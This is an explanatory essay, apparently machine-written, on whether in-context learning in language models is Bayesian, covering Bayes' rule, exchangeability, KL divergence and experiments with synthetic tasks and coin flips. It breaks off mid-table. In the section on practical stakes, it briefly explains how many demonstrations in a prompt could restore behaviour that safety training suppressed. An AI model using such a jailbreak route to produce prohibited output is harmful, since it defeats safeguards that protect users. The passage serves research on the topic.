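# Is In-Context Learning Bayesian? Demonstration Order, Hallucination and Jailbreaking in Large Language Models

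## In-context learning and Bayes' rule: the background

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour caused by the content of its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. For example, a model will often answer a question better if the prompt includes a few solved examples first. On one account of why this works, the model behaves as if it starts with a probability for each task it might be facing, uses Bayes' rule to update those probabilities based on the examples, and predicts from the result. Researchers disagree about how well this describes real models, partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because terms are used loosely, which makes clear definitions especially important.

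### From the next token to the demonstration

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Token probabilities differ from a stated belief, which is a probability that the model writes out in words when someone asks for it.

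A demonstration is a worked example in the prompt, usually an input with its answer. This prompt has two of them, followed by an input that still lacks an answer:

```
cold -> hot
tall -> short
early ->
```

No instruction names the task, yet a capable model will put much of its probability on "late".

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made prompts of this kind famous with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. The prompts typically contained 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in a 2,048-token window. On the trivia questions of the TriviaQA benchmark, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, all with the same weights. Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever the model learns this way is gone by the next conversation.

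Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met during training. The Bayesian account leans towards recognition, in which the model already has the candidate tasks and the demonstrations help to pick one out. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) also describe a rival idea, that training has built a learning algorithm into the network, perhaps something like gradient descent, which runs on the examples in the prompt. They regard the mechanism as unsettled. The two ideas may be compatible, since one can ask whether a model's predictions match Bayes' rule regardless of how it computes them.

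Models can also learn in context from material other than demonstrations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) counts learning a new language from the prompt as in-context learning. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which Google's Gemini 1.5 learned to translate from English into Kalamang, a language new to it, from teaching material in its prompt. But demonstrations suit a test of the Bayesian account particularly well, because an experimenter can count, swap and shuffle them.

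### Bayes' rule over a set of tasks

A latent task is the unobserved rule or source that the model is supposed to infer from the demonstrations. Mathematically, it is a statistical hypothesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) explains is a probability distribution over possible data sets. Specifying a latent task therefore means stating how probable it makes every possible demonstration.

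Let $T_1, \ldots, T_M$ be the latent tasks and $D$ the demonstrations. Bayes' rule is then

$$P(T_m \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid T_m)\,P(T_m)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(D \mid T_j)\,P(T_j)}$$

The prior, $P(T_m)$, is the probability of a task before any demonstration. The likelihood, $P(D \mid T_m)$, is the probability that the task assigns to the demonstrations. The posterior, $P(T_m \mid D)$, is the probability of the task once the demonstrations are in, and the denominator only makes the posteriors add up to one. The prediction for the next item $x$ averages over the tasks, with the posterior as weights:

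$$P(x \mid D) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} P(x \mid T_m)\,P(T_m \mid D)$$

This average is the posterior predictive. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, define their Bayesian model in this form and state explicitly that the demonstrations may affect the prediction only through the posterior over tasks. This condition excludes, for example, a model that favours an answer merely because it came last in the prompt.

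Bayes' rule can be applied to the prompt above with invented numbers. Suppose only two tasks are possible, "give the opposite" with a prior of 0.2 and "give a related word" with a prior of 0.8, and that the opposite task gives each correct answer a probability of 0.9 while the related-word task gives it 0.3. Each demonstration is then three times as probable under the opposite task, so each one triples the odds in that task's favour, from 1:4 to 3:4 to 9:4. The posterior for "give the opposite" rises from 0.20 to 0.43 to 0.69, and the posterior predictive for "late" rises from 0.42 to 0.56 to 0.72.

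A low prior delays this process, but only a prior of exactly zero prevents it. If the opposite task had started with a prior of one in a thousand, seven demonstrations of the same strength would still have raised its probability above one half.

The likelihood covers everything in a demonstration, not only the pairing of input and answer. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on the Bayesian account lists the kind of input, the set of possible answers, the format and the input-answer pairing as separate sources of evidence. In an experiment it reports on 12 models, performance barely fell when researchers replaced the answers in the demonstrations with random ones from the permitted set. It fell by up to 16 percentage points more when they also replaced the input sentences with random sentences from an outside collection. Ordinary supervised learning would fail with random answers, but a Bayesian predictor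 would lose only the evidence from the input-answer pairing.

That fits the account, but the same post describes GPT-3 learning an artificial task, mapping sports to animals, in which the pairing did matter. The post suggests that in-context learning may behave differently on artificial tasks, and leaves this for further study. It adds that Bayesian inference could still explain some of these cases if a latent task is a combination of simpler parts. Both ideas are reasonable, but if the account can explain either result, neither result tests it.

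### Seven heads in ten flips

A coin is a cleaner example, because anyone can compute the right answer. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, by Gupta, Corona and colleagues, tests real language models with biased coins for much the same reason.

Let the latent task be the coin's bias $\theta$, its probability of landing heads. The bias can take any value between 0 and 1, so the sums above become integrals. Take a uniform prior, which treats every bias as equally plausible at the start, and suppose ten flips give seven heads. A coin of bias $\theta$ produces that particular sequence with probability $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$. The posterior is proportional to the same expression, and the posterior predictive for heads is

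$$P(\text{heads} \mid D) = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta \cdot \theta^{7}(1-\theta)^{3}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{7}(1-\theta)^{3}\,d\theta} = \frac{8}{12} \approx 0.667$$

The prediction of 0.667 is lower than the observed frequency of 0.7 because the uniform prior acts like two extra flips, one heads and one tails. The difference shrinks as data accumulate. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the prediction is 701/1002, or about 0.6996. A prior that strongly favoured fair coins would have made the first prediction much closer to one half, so 0.667 is the right Bayesian answer only under the uniform prior.

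Any sequence with seven heads and three tails has the likelihood $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$, regardless of the order of the flips. Multiplying the predictions one flip at a time leads to the same conclusion. If the heads all come first, the predictor assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 7/8, then assigns the tails 1/9, 2/10 and 3/11. If the tails come first, the individual probabilities are different, but the product is still 1/1320 and the prediction for the eleventh flip is still 8/12. Reordering the flips can therefore change a Bayesian predictor's intermediate predictions, but not the probability of the whole sequence or the prediction that follows it.

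### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Data are exchangeable when their joint probability is the same in every order:

$$P(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n) = P(Z_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, Z_{\sigma(n)})$$

for every length $n$ and every reshuffling $\sigma$. Words in a sentence fail this badly. Patients in a randomised trial satisfy it by design, and Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use such a trial as their main illustration: 100 people with headaches, each of whom is or is not free of symptoms after four hours, where it should make no difference which patient comes first in the records.

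Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Flips of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable but not independent for someone predicting them, since seeing one head raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that this kind of example is, in a sense, the only kind. Under mild conditions, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had drawn a hidden parameter once and then drawn every item independently from the distribution that the parameter fixes. In symbols, there is a prior $\pi$ such that

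$$P(z_1, \ldots, z_n) = \int \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(z_i \mid \theta) \right) \pi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

De Finetti's original proof covered sequences of binary outcomes, such as coin flips. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) recounts how Hewitt, Savage and others extended the result to far more general data.

The theorem matters for language models because it can show from a model's predictions alone that the model is Bayesian, without the need to find a prior inside the network. If a model assigns a sequence of demonstrations the same probability in every order, then some prior and some likelihood reproduce its predictions exactly, and those predictions are posterior predictives. *Pre-training and in-context learning IS Bayesian inference a la De Finetti* (2024) builds on the implication that any sequence model that ignores order is already a Bayesian predictor,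 even if its builders never wrote down a latent variable. Falck and colleagues stress that the implication holds in both directions. A Bayesian model that treats the demonstrations as independent draws from one latent task must be exchangeable, so a model that is not exchangeable cannot be Bayesian in this sense.

Demonstrations that an experimenter picks at random are exchangeable, but a language model may not treat them that way, though people often assume it does. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) applies de Finetti's result to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only if the transformer's own distribution is exchangeable, which training does not guarantee.

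The theorem also requires an infinite sequence. If you draw both cards from a deck of one red and one black, red-then-black and black-then-red are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of independent, identically distributed draws can match them, because any such mixture gives some probability to two cards of the same colour. Prompts are finite, so the theorem applies to a model's predictions only if they could be extended to sequences of any length and remain exchangeable.

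### Log loss and KL divergence

Few real predictors will match a Bayesian one exactly, so a test needs a measure of how far off they are. Log loss scores a single prediction as minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. If the predictor above gives heads a probability of 0.667 and heads comes up, its log loss is $-\ln(0.667)$, about 0.405 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Log loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one.

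KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra log loss that a predictor pays on average for using one distribution, $q$, when the data follow another, $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If the coin's true bias is 0.7 and the predictor outputs 0.667, the KL divergence is about 0.0025 nats per flip. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

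Log loss is also the main reason to expect Bayesian behaviour. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text, adjusts a model's weights to lower its average log loss on the next token. If each training document comes from a randomly chosen latent task that shapes the whole document, the predictor with the lowest possible average log loss is the posterior predictive. A model that came close to this minimum would have to predict much as a Bayesian does, even though Bayesian inference is not an explicit goal of training.

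The argument has a gap, though, because a prompt full of unrelated demonstrations does not look much like a training document. Stanford AI Lab treats the abrupt jumps between demonstrations as noise, and uses KL divergence to measure the signal, meaning how well the prompt distinguishes the right task from other possible tasks. The lab proves that, in a simplified setting, the prediction becomes correct as the number of demonstrations grows, provided that the signal exceeds the noise. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) rightly warns that such results do not prove that an arbitrary prompt in ordinary language triggers Bayesian inference, or that training itself is Bayesian updating of the weights.

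The claim that a model is Bayesian can be exact or approximate, and evidence against the exact claim may not refute the approximate one. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that failures of exchangeability refute an exact match with a posterior predictive, but argues that a model's total log loss can still stay close to that of a Bayesian predictor if the KL divergence between their predictions stays small.

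### What hangs on the answer

Four practical matters depend on how far the Bayesian account holds. The most obvious is the order of demonstrations, which should not affect a Bayesian predictor that treats them as exchangeable but often does affect real models.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce output that its safety training was meant to prevent. If that training only lowers the prior on harmful behaviour, an attacker can restore the behaviour with enough demonstrations, as in the one-in-a-thousand case above. Arora and colleagues test this directly. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also lists the context window, the text a model can take in at once, as a potential route for jailbreaks.

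Hallucination, the fluent production of false content, would be easier to anticipate if one could recover a model's implied posterior and see how widely it spreads. Falck and colleagues use the narrower term "introspective hallucinations" for violations of the martingale property, which requires a prediction to stay the same on average after the model adds its own generated data to the prompt.

If demonstrations work as evidence, the best ones are probable under the intended task and improbable under competing tasks. These are not necessarily the ones that look most typical or most similar to the question being asked.

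## How to state the Bayesian hypothesis so that it can fail

The bare claim that in-context learning is Bayesian is untestable because it doesn't specify the prior, the likelihood, the prompts it covers or how closely the model's predictions must match Bayesian ones. The two main arguments for expecting Bayesian behaviour, one from the training objective and one from the structure of text, hold only under certain conditions, which a testable version of the claim must state.

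### Why log loss rewards the posterior predictive

Suppose that every training sequence comes from a latent task drawn afresh from a prior. Fix the text so far. For someone who knows the prior but not the task, the next token follows the posterior predictive, $B$. If a model predicts with some other distribution $q$, its average log loss at that point is

$$-\sum_x B(x)\ln q(x) \;=\; -\sum_x B(x)\ln B(x) \;+\; \sum_x B(x)\ln\frac{B(x)}{q(x)}$$

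The first term on the right does not depend on the model. The second is the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(B \,\|\, q)$, which is zero only when $q$ equals $B$. Any model's excess loss, averaged over all prefixes, therefore equals its average KL divergence from the posterior predictive. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* for networks that take a whole dataset as input.

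After seven heads in ten flips, for example, predicting the observed frequency of 0.7 instead of the posterior predictive's 0.667 adds about 0.0026 nats of log loss, on average over coins with uniformly distributed biases. On a coin whose bias is exactly 0.7, however, predicting 0.7 gives the lower expected loss. The posterior predictive is best on average over the prior, but it can do worse than another predictor on many individual tasks.

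The argument assumes that the network has enough capacity to represent $B$, which Müller and colleagues build into their proof, and that the network learns the solution in training, which can fail to happen even on small problems. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) trained transformers to predict functions on 16 symbols. Half the functions were rotations, which add a constant and wrap round, and half were arbitrary one-to-one mappings. After three input-output pairs that fit a rotation, the odds in favour of a rotation are 210 to 1, because the first pair fixes the constant and makes the other two certain, whereas an arbitrary mapping gives them probabilities of 1/15 and 1/14. With ordinary integers as tokens, the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the transformer's predictions was within 0.12 bits of the Bayesian value on average. When the experimenters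 renamed the symbols at random in every sequence and gave their order in a header, the error was 1.28 bits. The prompt still contained enough information to compute the Bayesian answer, but the transformer did not learn to do so, and neither did models up to 112 times larger.

Finally, test prompts have to resemble the training data. Training loss is an average, so if prompts of some type make up a millionth of the training contexts, a model's loss could be one nat too high on all of them and raise the average by only a millionth of a nat. Prompts full of unrelated demonstrations may well be that rare.

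### Hidden Markov models and GINC

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) addressed this mismatch in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, which contains the proof behind the Stanford AI Lab post. They treat pretraining text as a mixture of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves through a chain of unobserved states, each depending on the one before, and each state emits a token. The latent task, called a concept, sets the probabilities of moving between states and stays the same throughout a document. For example, Wikipedia biographies tend to go from name to nationality to occupation.

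A prompt consists of short texts that share a concept, separated by a delimiter such as a line break. Each text starts afresh, as in "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". No ordinary biography goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Would a predictor that predicts documents in a perfectly Bayesian way still recover the right concept from this prompt?

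Let $\theta^*$ be the concept behind the prompt, $\theta$ any other concept and $S_n$ the $n$ demonstrations. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\theta \mid S_n)}{P(\theta^* \mid S_n)} = \frac{P(\theta)}{P(\theta^*)}\,e^{\,n r_n(\theta)}, \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{P(S_n \mid \theta)}{P(S_n \mid \theta^*)}$$

If $r_n$ settles at a negative number, the wrong concept loses its weight exponentially fast. Every demonstration contributes evidence against $\theta$, while the unnatural joins contribute errors of limited size. The right concept wins if, for every other $\theta$,

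$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens in a demonstration, and $\mathrm{KL}_j$ measures how well token $j$ separates the two concepts. The terms on the right bound the errors from starting each demonstration afresh and from the delimiter. Longer demonstrations help because only the left side grows with $k$.

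The theorem that Xie and colleagues prove under this condition covers only the most probable answer, in the limit of infinitely many demonstrations, so a model could satisfy it and still assign badly wrong probabilities. It also assumes that the model reproduces the pretraining distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurs in pretraining. The theorem doesn't make the demonstrations exchangeable, because in its setting the hidden state can carry information across a delimiter. Even a model that does exact Bayesian inference over documents could therefore change its prediction when the demonstrations are reordered.

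Later theory relaxed some of these assumptions, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). One result it describes bounds the error by $\ln(N)/\tau$ for a mixture of $N$ components and a context of length $\tau$. The intuition comes from the simplest case, a Bayesian predictor that gives $N$ sources equal prior probability. It always assigns a sequence at least $1/N$ of the probability that the right source assigns. Its total extra log loss is therefore at most $\ln N$, or 6.9 nats for a thousand sources, however long the sequence.

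Xie and colleagues built GINC to accompany the theory. It is an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, answered more accurately with more and longer demonstrations, though accuracy also varied with the order of the demonstrations. In-context learning failed when the training documents all came from one concept or had random transitions. It also failed on prompts from concepts outside the training set, as expected of a predictor whose prior gives those concepts no weight.

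On GINC with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 16-layer transformer had a validation loss of 1.33 and answered 84.7% of prompts correctly. An LSTM had a slightly worse loss, 1.35, but answered 95.8% correctly. Models with nearly equal loss on documents can therefore differ widely in accuracy on prompts, so a low pretraining loss is weak evidence that a model uses demonstrations in a Bayesian way.

### Transformers trained to be Bayesian

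Müller and colleagues instead wanted a fast substitute for Bayesian computation, so they trained a transformer on the same kind of problem they would later give it. They drew an artificial dataset from a chosen prior, hid some of its labels, trained the transformer to predict them, and repeated this with new datasets. For Gaussian processes, a family of random functions whose posterior predictive has an exact formula, the network's averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. But they had removed the signals that mark each item's position, so their network ignores order by construction, whereas an ordinary language model has to learn to ignore it.

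Later experiments used tasks too numerous to memorise. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained a transformer with 2.67 million parameters on 100,000 of the roughly $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible one-to-one mappings of 20 symbols. On inputs that had not yet appeared in the sequence, the KL divergence between its predictions and the exact posterior predictive averaged 0.0008 nats. They claim only that the network computes the right function from prompt to prediction.

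Successful training should produce a match with the Bayesian predictor on the training distribution anyway. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, therefore worked out where a Bayesian predictor with the training prior would go wrong, and checked whether transformers went wrong by the same amount. In one test, each token stood for a pair of symbols that had evolved independently throughout training. They then shuffled the token labels, which broke the independence. A Bayesian predictor whose prior rules out dependence can never adapt to this, and they calculated that it would keep losing 2.237 bits per token. On the test sequences, the Bayesian predictor lost 2.299 bits and the transformer lost 2.309.

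They also replaced one or both of the rules governing the pairs partway through a sequence. Replacing both should raise the loss twice as much as replacing one. The predicted increase was 0.345 bits, and the measured increase was 0.350. As they acknowledge, any predictor that treats the two parts separately and symmetrically would show this doubling, so the match is poor evidence for Bayes. The shuffled-label test is better because it predicts the size of a failure that a more flexible learner would eventually have overcome. All these models were small, with at most 26 million parameters and 64 symbols.

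### Which prior does training produce?

The experiments so far mostly gave the network a fresh task in every sequence. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, limited the supply. Each task was a linear rule with eight hidden coefficients, and training used a fixed set of $M$ rules $w^{(1)}, \ldots, w^{(M)}$, drawn in advance from a Gaussian distribution. A Bayesian whose prior covers only those rules estimates the coefficients as

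$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. A Bayesian with the full Gaussian as its prior performs ridge regression instead, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The first predictor has the lowest possible training loss for every $M$, so the argument from the training objective always favours it. (The loss here was squared error, which rewards only the right average prediction and is indifferent to its spread.)

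With up to about 64 rules, the transformer matched the first predictor and did badly on new rules. With more, it moved towards ridge regression and could solve new rules. More training data made the transformer more like the first predictor below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, and more like ridge regression above it, even though its training loss was then higher than it could have been. Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian, meaning with respect to the training tasks. GINC looks like the low-diversity case, since it has five concepts and models trained on it fail on new ones.

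Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reject that label, because ridge regression is itself Bayesian under the Gaussian prior. They call the two predictors memorising ($M$) and generalising ($G$), and describe a transformer's output as $pM + (1-p)G$. The weight $p$ depends on how well each predictor fits the training data and how complex it is:

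$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

$N$ is the amount of training, and $\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the two predictors, each estimated by compressing the predictor's code and data. Early in training, the complexity term outweighs the loss term, which favours the simpler, generalising predictor. The loss term grows with training, which explains why some transformers first generalise and later memorise.

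With only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to fit in each setting, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the predictions of transformers trained on regression, and did about as well on two other kinds of task. It also correctly implied that the training time before the switch to memorising grows faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute part of the earlier finding. In one of their settings, transformers kept drifting slowly towards memorising even at high task diversity, which suggests that the threshold may partly reflect training length. However, their fits cover only sequences from the training tasks, and only settings in which two predictors account for nearly all of the transformers' behaviour.

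A single prediction may not identify the prior, because different priors can give the same probability. A predictor certain that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5, and so does one that thinks the bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Their probabilities for two heads in a row differ, at 0.25 and 0.34. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, therefore had trained transformers continue a prompt many times, and estimated the latent task from each long continuation. The spread of the estimates shows the implied posterior, or the implied prior if the prompt is empty. With this method, they found the same shifts between memorising and generalising. On regression prompts from outside the training tasks, though, the recovered posterior matched neither the memorising nor the generalising predictor, and they could not tell whether the transformer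 or the method was at fault.

### Gradient descent, matching and copying

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the Bayesian account alongside a gradient-descent account, in which a transformer fits a small model to the demonstrations as it processes the prompt. Researchers have constructed weights that make a transformer do this for linear regression. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) cites experiments suggesting that training finds such weights, while Raventós and colleagues wanted more evidence that trained transformers match these constructions.

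On linear regression, the Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts can coincide. Gradient descent on squared error with the right penalty, run until it converges, gives the ridge regression solution, which is the Bayesian estimate under a Gaussian prior. If gradient descent stops early, the two differ. Suppose there is one coefficient with a standard Gaussian prior, the noise variance is 0.25, and every demonstration has input 1 and output 1. The Bayesian estimate is 0.8 after one demonstration and 0.89 after two, and it approaches 1 as more are added. A single fixed-size gradient step on the average error, tuned to give 0.8 after one demonstration, gives 0.8 for any number of them. The accounts also differ when there are few training tasks, because a Bayesian estimate that uses the training prior is pulled toward those tasks, while plain gradient descent from a neutral start is not. The low-diversity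 results of Raventós and colleagues fit the Bayesian account better, but their high-diversity results cannot distinguish the two.

Matching is a simpler idea, in which the model takes a vote among the demonstrated answers, weighting each by how similar its input is to the new one. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) develops an account of this type from the same hidden Markov setting as Xie and colleagues, so matching need not contradict Bayes. When many demonstrations resemble the new input, a vote and a posterior predictive may be almost equal. But a pure vote cannot produce an answer that no demonstration contains, so after "cold -> hot" and "tall -> short", it gives "late" zero probability.

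Copying is another possible rival to the Bayesian hypothesis. Some circuits in transformers, called induction heads, complete a repeated pattern with whatever token followed it before. Feder and Urbanke tested when this helps. If the next token does not depend on the current one, an earlier continuation carries no special information, and neither the Bayesian nor the transformer gained from the order of the tokens. In a source with strong dependence, after 64 tokens, using the order improved the Bayesian's predictions by 0.262 bits and the transformer's by 0.263. When a token appeared for the first time, leaving nothing to copy, transformers still used what other contexts revealed and came within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian. A network that always copied would have failed both tests. But a network could use copying as one step in computing a Bayesian prediction, so copying is a rival only if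 it happens whether or not it is informative.

### Four strengths of the claim

The Bayesian claim comes in at least four strengths, and different evidence refutes each.

| Strength | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior prediction | On every prompt covered, the model's probabilities equal the posterior predictive | One reliable difference beyond numerical error, such as a joint probability that changes when exchangeable demonstrations change order |
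| Approximate posterior prediction | On nearly all prompts covered, the KL divergence stays below a stated limit | A recognisable class of covered prompts on which the divergence exceeds the limit |
| Log loss close to a Bayesian's | On stated data, the model's average log loss is within a stated margin of the Bayesian predictor's | A gap in loss larger than the margin |
| Useful description | A Bayesian formula predicts the model's behaviour in new conditions at least as well as equally flexible rivals do | A rival that predicts better, or a prior that needs refitting for every new set of prompts |

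Approximate prediction and close log loss are different claims, because excess loss equals average KL divergence in the identity above only if the data come from the Bayesian's own prior and likelihood. Suppose that a coin is fair, a Bayesian with a mistaken prior gives heads a probability of 0.4, and a language model gives heads 0.6. Their average log losses are identical even though their predictions are far apart. Nobody knows the true source of natural text, so equal loss on real prompts does not show that a model predicts what the Bayesian predicts. Even if the source is known, a model can have a small average excess loss and still be badly wrong on a rare type of prompt.

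The hypothesis's stated limit matters as much as its strength. Dalal and colleagues also gave their tasks to frontier language models. The models' predictions moved in the Bayesian direction, but their calibration error was about 55 times that of the small transformer trained for the tasks. This figure is rough because the researchers could see only part of each model's output probabilities. A gap of that size would refute a claim of near-exact prediction, but might be consistent with the claim that the Bayesian account is a useful description.

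None of the four describes how the network computes its predictions. Feder and Urbanke warn that agreement in loss "does not establish posterior computation".

### How a free prior empties the claim

If we can choose any prior and likelihood, every language model is exactly Bayesian, so calling a model Bayesian gives no information about it. For any model, we can define a single latent task whose likelihood is the model's own probability for every sequence, and give that task a prior of one. The posterior then never changes, and the posterior predictive equals the model's output on every prompt. This works even for a model that always repeats the last answer in the prompt.

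The claim that in-context learning is Bayesian becomes testable when it restricts which tasks the prior covers and how demonstrations are drawn from them. If the demonstrations must be independent draws given the latent task, their order cannot matter. If the tasks must be the ones that generated the training data, the memorising predictor is the only candidate, and Raventós and colleagues refuted it with transformers trained on many tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that one should ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. This is fair in their case, because their Gaussian prior was the distribution that generated the tasks, and their few fitted parameters predicted results across many training conditions. For a commercial language model no such distribution is known, and someone who changes the prior after each failure can protect the claim indefinitely.

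A version that can fail might read as follows. For prompts of up to 100 independent coin flips, this model's probability of heads, after $h$ heads in $n$ flips, is

$$\frac{h + a}{n + a + b}$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted once on separate prompts, and with a KL divergence below 0.01 nats on 95% of the test prompts. Setting $a = b = 1$ gives the uniform prior. A model that gave much more weight to recent flips would fail, and so would one that needed different values of $a$ and $b$ for each coin. A defender could then propose that the model expects the coin's bias to drift, which would explain the extra weight on recent flips. That is a perfectly good Bayesian hypothesis, but it is a new one, and it needs new data.

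## How to compare token probabilities with a known posterior

The most direct way to test the Bayesian account is to give a language model data from a simple source whose posterior predictive is easy to calculate, and compare it with the model's token probabilities. Researchers have mostly used coin flips, and their results range from close agreement to clear failure. The results depend heavily on how they wrote the prompt and what else they compared the model with.

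### The procedure

The experimenter fixes the prior and the likelihood before looking at any output. For a coin, fixing the prior means choosing $a$ and $b$ in the formula $(h+a)/(n+a+b)$. The experimenter then generates sequences from coins with many different biases, writes each into a prompt, and reads the probabilities the model gives to heads and tails as the next item. The set includes some very short sequences, because these are the most informative.

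Some models split "tails" into two tokens, so Gupta and colleagues multiply the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first. They then divide each answer's probability by the total for the permitted answers, so that heads and tails add up to one. Some earlier work instead used a softmax, which exponentiates the probabilities before dividing and makes the results nearly equal when the probabilities are small. If a model gives heads 0.008 and tails 0.002, plain division gives heads 0.8, but the softmax gives 0.5015.

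Dividing also hides whatever probability the model put on other tokens. If the permitted answers have a total probability of $M$, the model's full extra log loss in bits is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(B \,\|\, q) + \log_2 \frac{1}{M}$$

where $B$ is the exact answer and $q$ the model's distribution after the division. The 2026 revision of *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* reports both parts. With four flips in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B put about 91% of its probability on the permitted symbols, which costs about 0.14 bits. With 256 flips the share was above 99.9% and the cost almost vanished.

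If the prompt offers lettered options, a model can favor one letter regardless of the answer it stands for. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, therefore ask every question twice, once with A for heads and once with A for tails, and average the results. Scores can also be wrong when software returns only the most probable tokens. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, noticed that two quite different models had identical scores. Some permitted answers had never appeared among the returned tokens, so the scoring code had assigned them a tiny default probability, and the scores reflected that default instead of the models' probabilities.

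The final step is to compute the KL divergence with the exact distribution first, KL(exact ‖ model), because only that direction gives the model's extra log loss, and to repeat the calculation for a predictor that is not Bayesian. A small divergence is weak evidence that the model is Bayesian if a crude rule does as well.

### Biased coins and fading evidence

Gupta and colleagues tested Gemma-2, Phi, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMoE, with and without instruction tuning. They also tested the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured total variation distance, which for a coin is the absolute difference between two probabilities of heads.

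Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads when averaged over 50 wordings of the prompt. Stating the coin's bias barely helped. Models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever the prompt said, and tuned models did better mainly when the stated bias was 0% or 100%. Showing actual flips worked better. Three flips brought predictions noticeably closer to the coin's bias, but a gap remained even after 100, and larger Pythia models were no better than smaller ones at learning from the flips. A Bayesian would also show some of this gap, because it learns gradually. After three flips of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.32 on average.

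To study updating itself, they changed the coin partway through. The first 50 flips had a bias of 0.75 and the next 50 a bias of 0.25. They compared the model's predictions with a Bayesian rule that shrinks its old counts before adding each new flip:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + [\text{heads}], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + [\text{tails}], \qquad P(\text{heads}) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

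The brackets equal 1 if the flip had that result and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$ this is the ordinary Bayesian update. With a smaller $\gamma$, the sum of the two counts cannot grow beyond about $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the rule can use at most about that many flips' worth of evidence.

| Model | Fitted $\gamma$ | Most evidence held (flips) | Fitted $\gamma$, instruction-tuned | Most evidence held (flips) |
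|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
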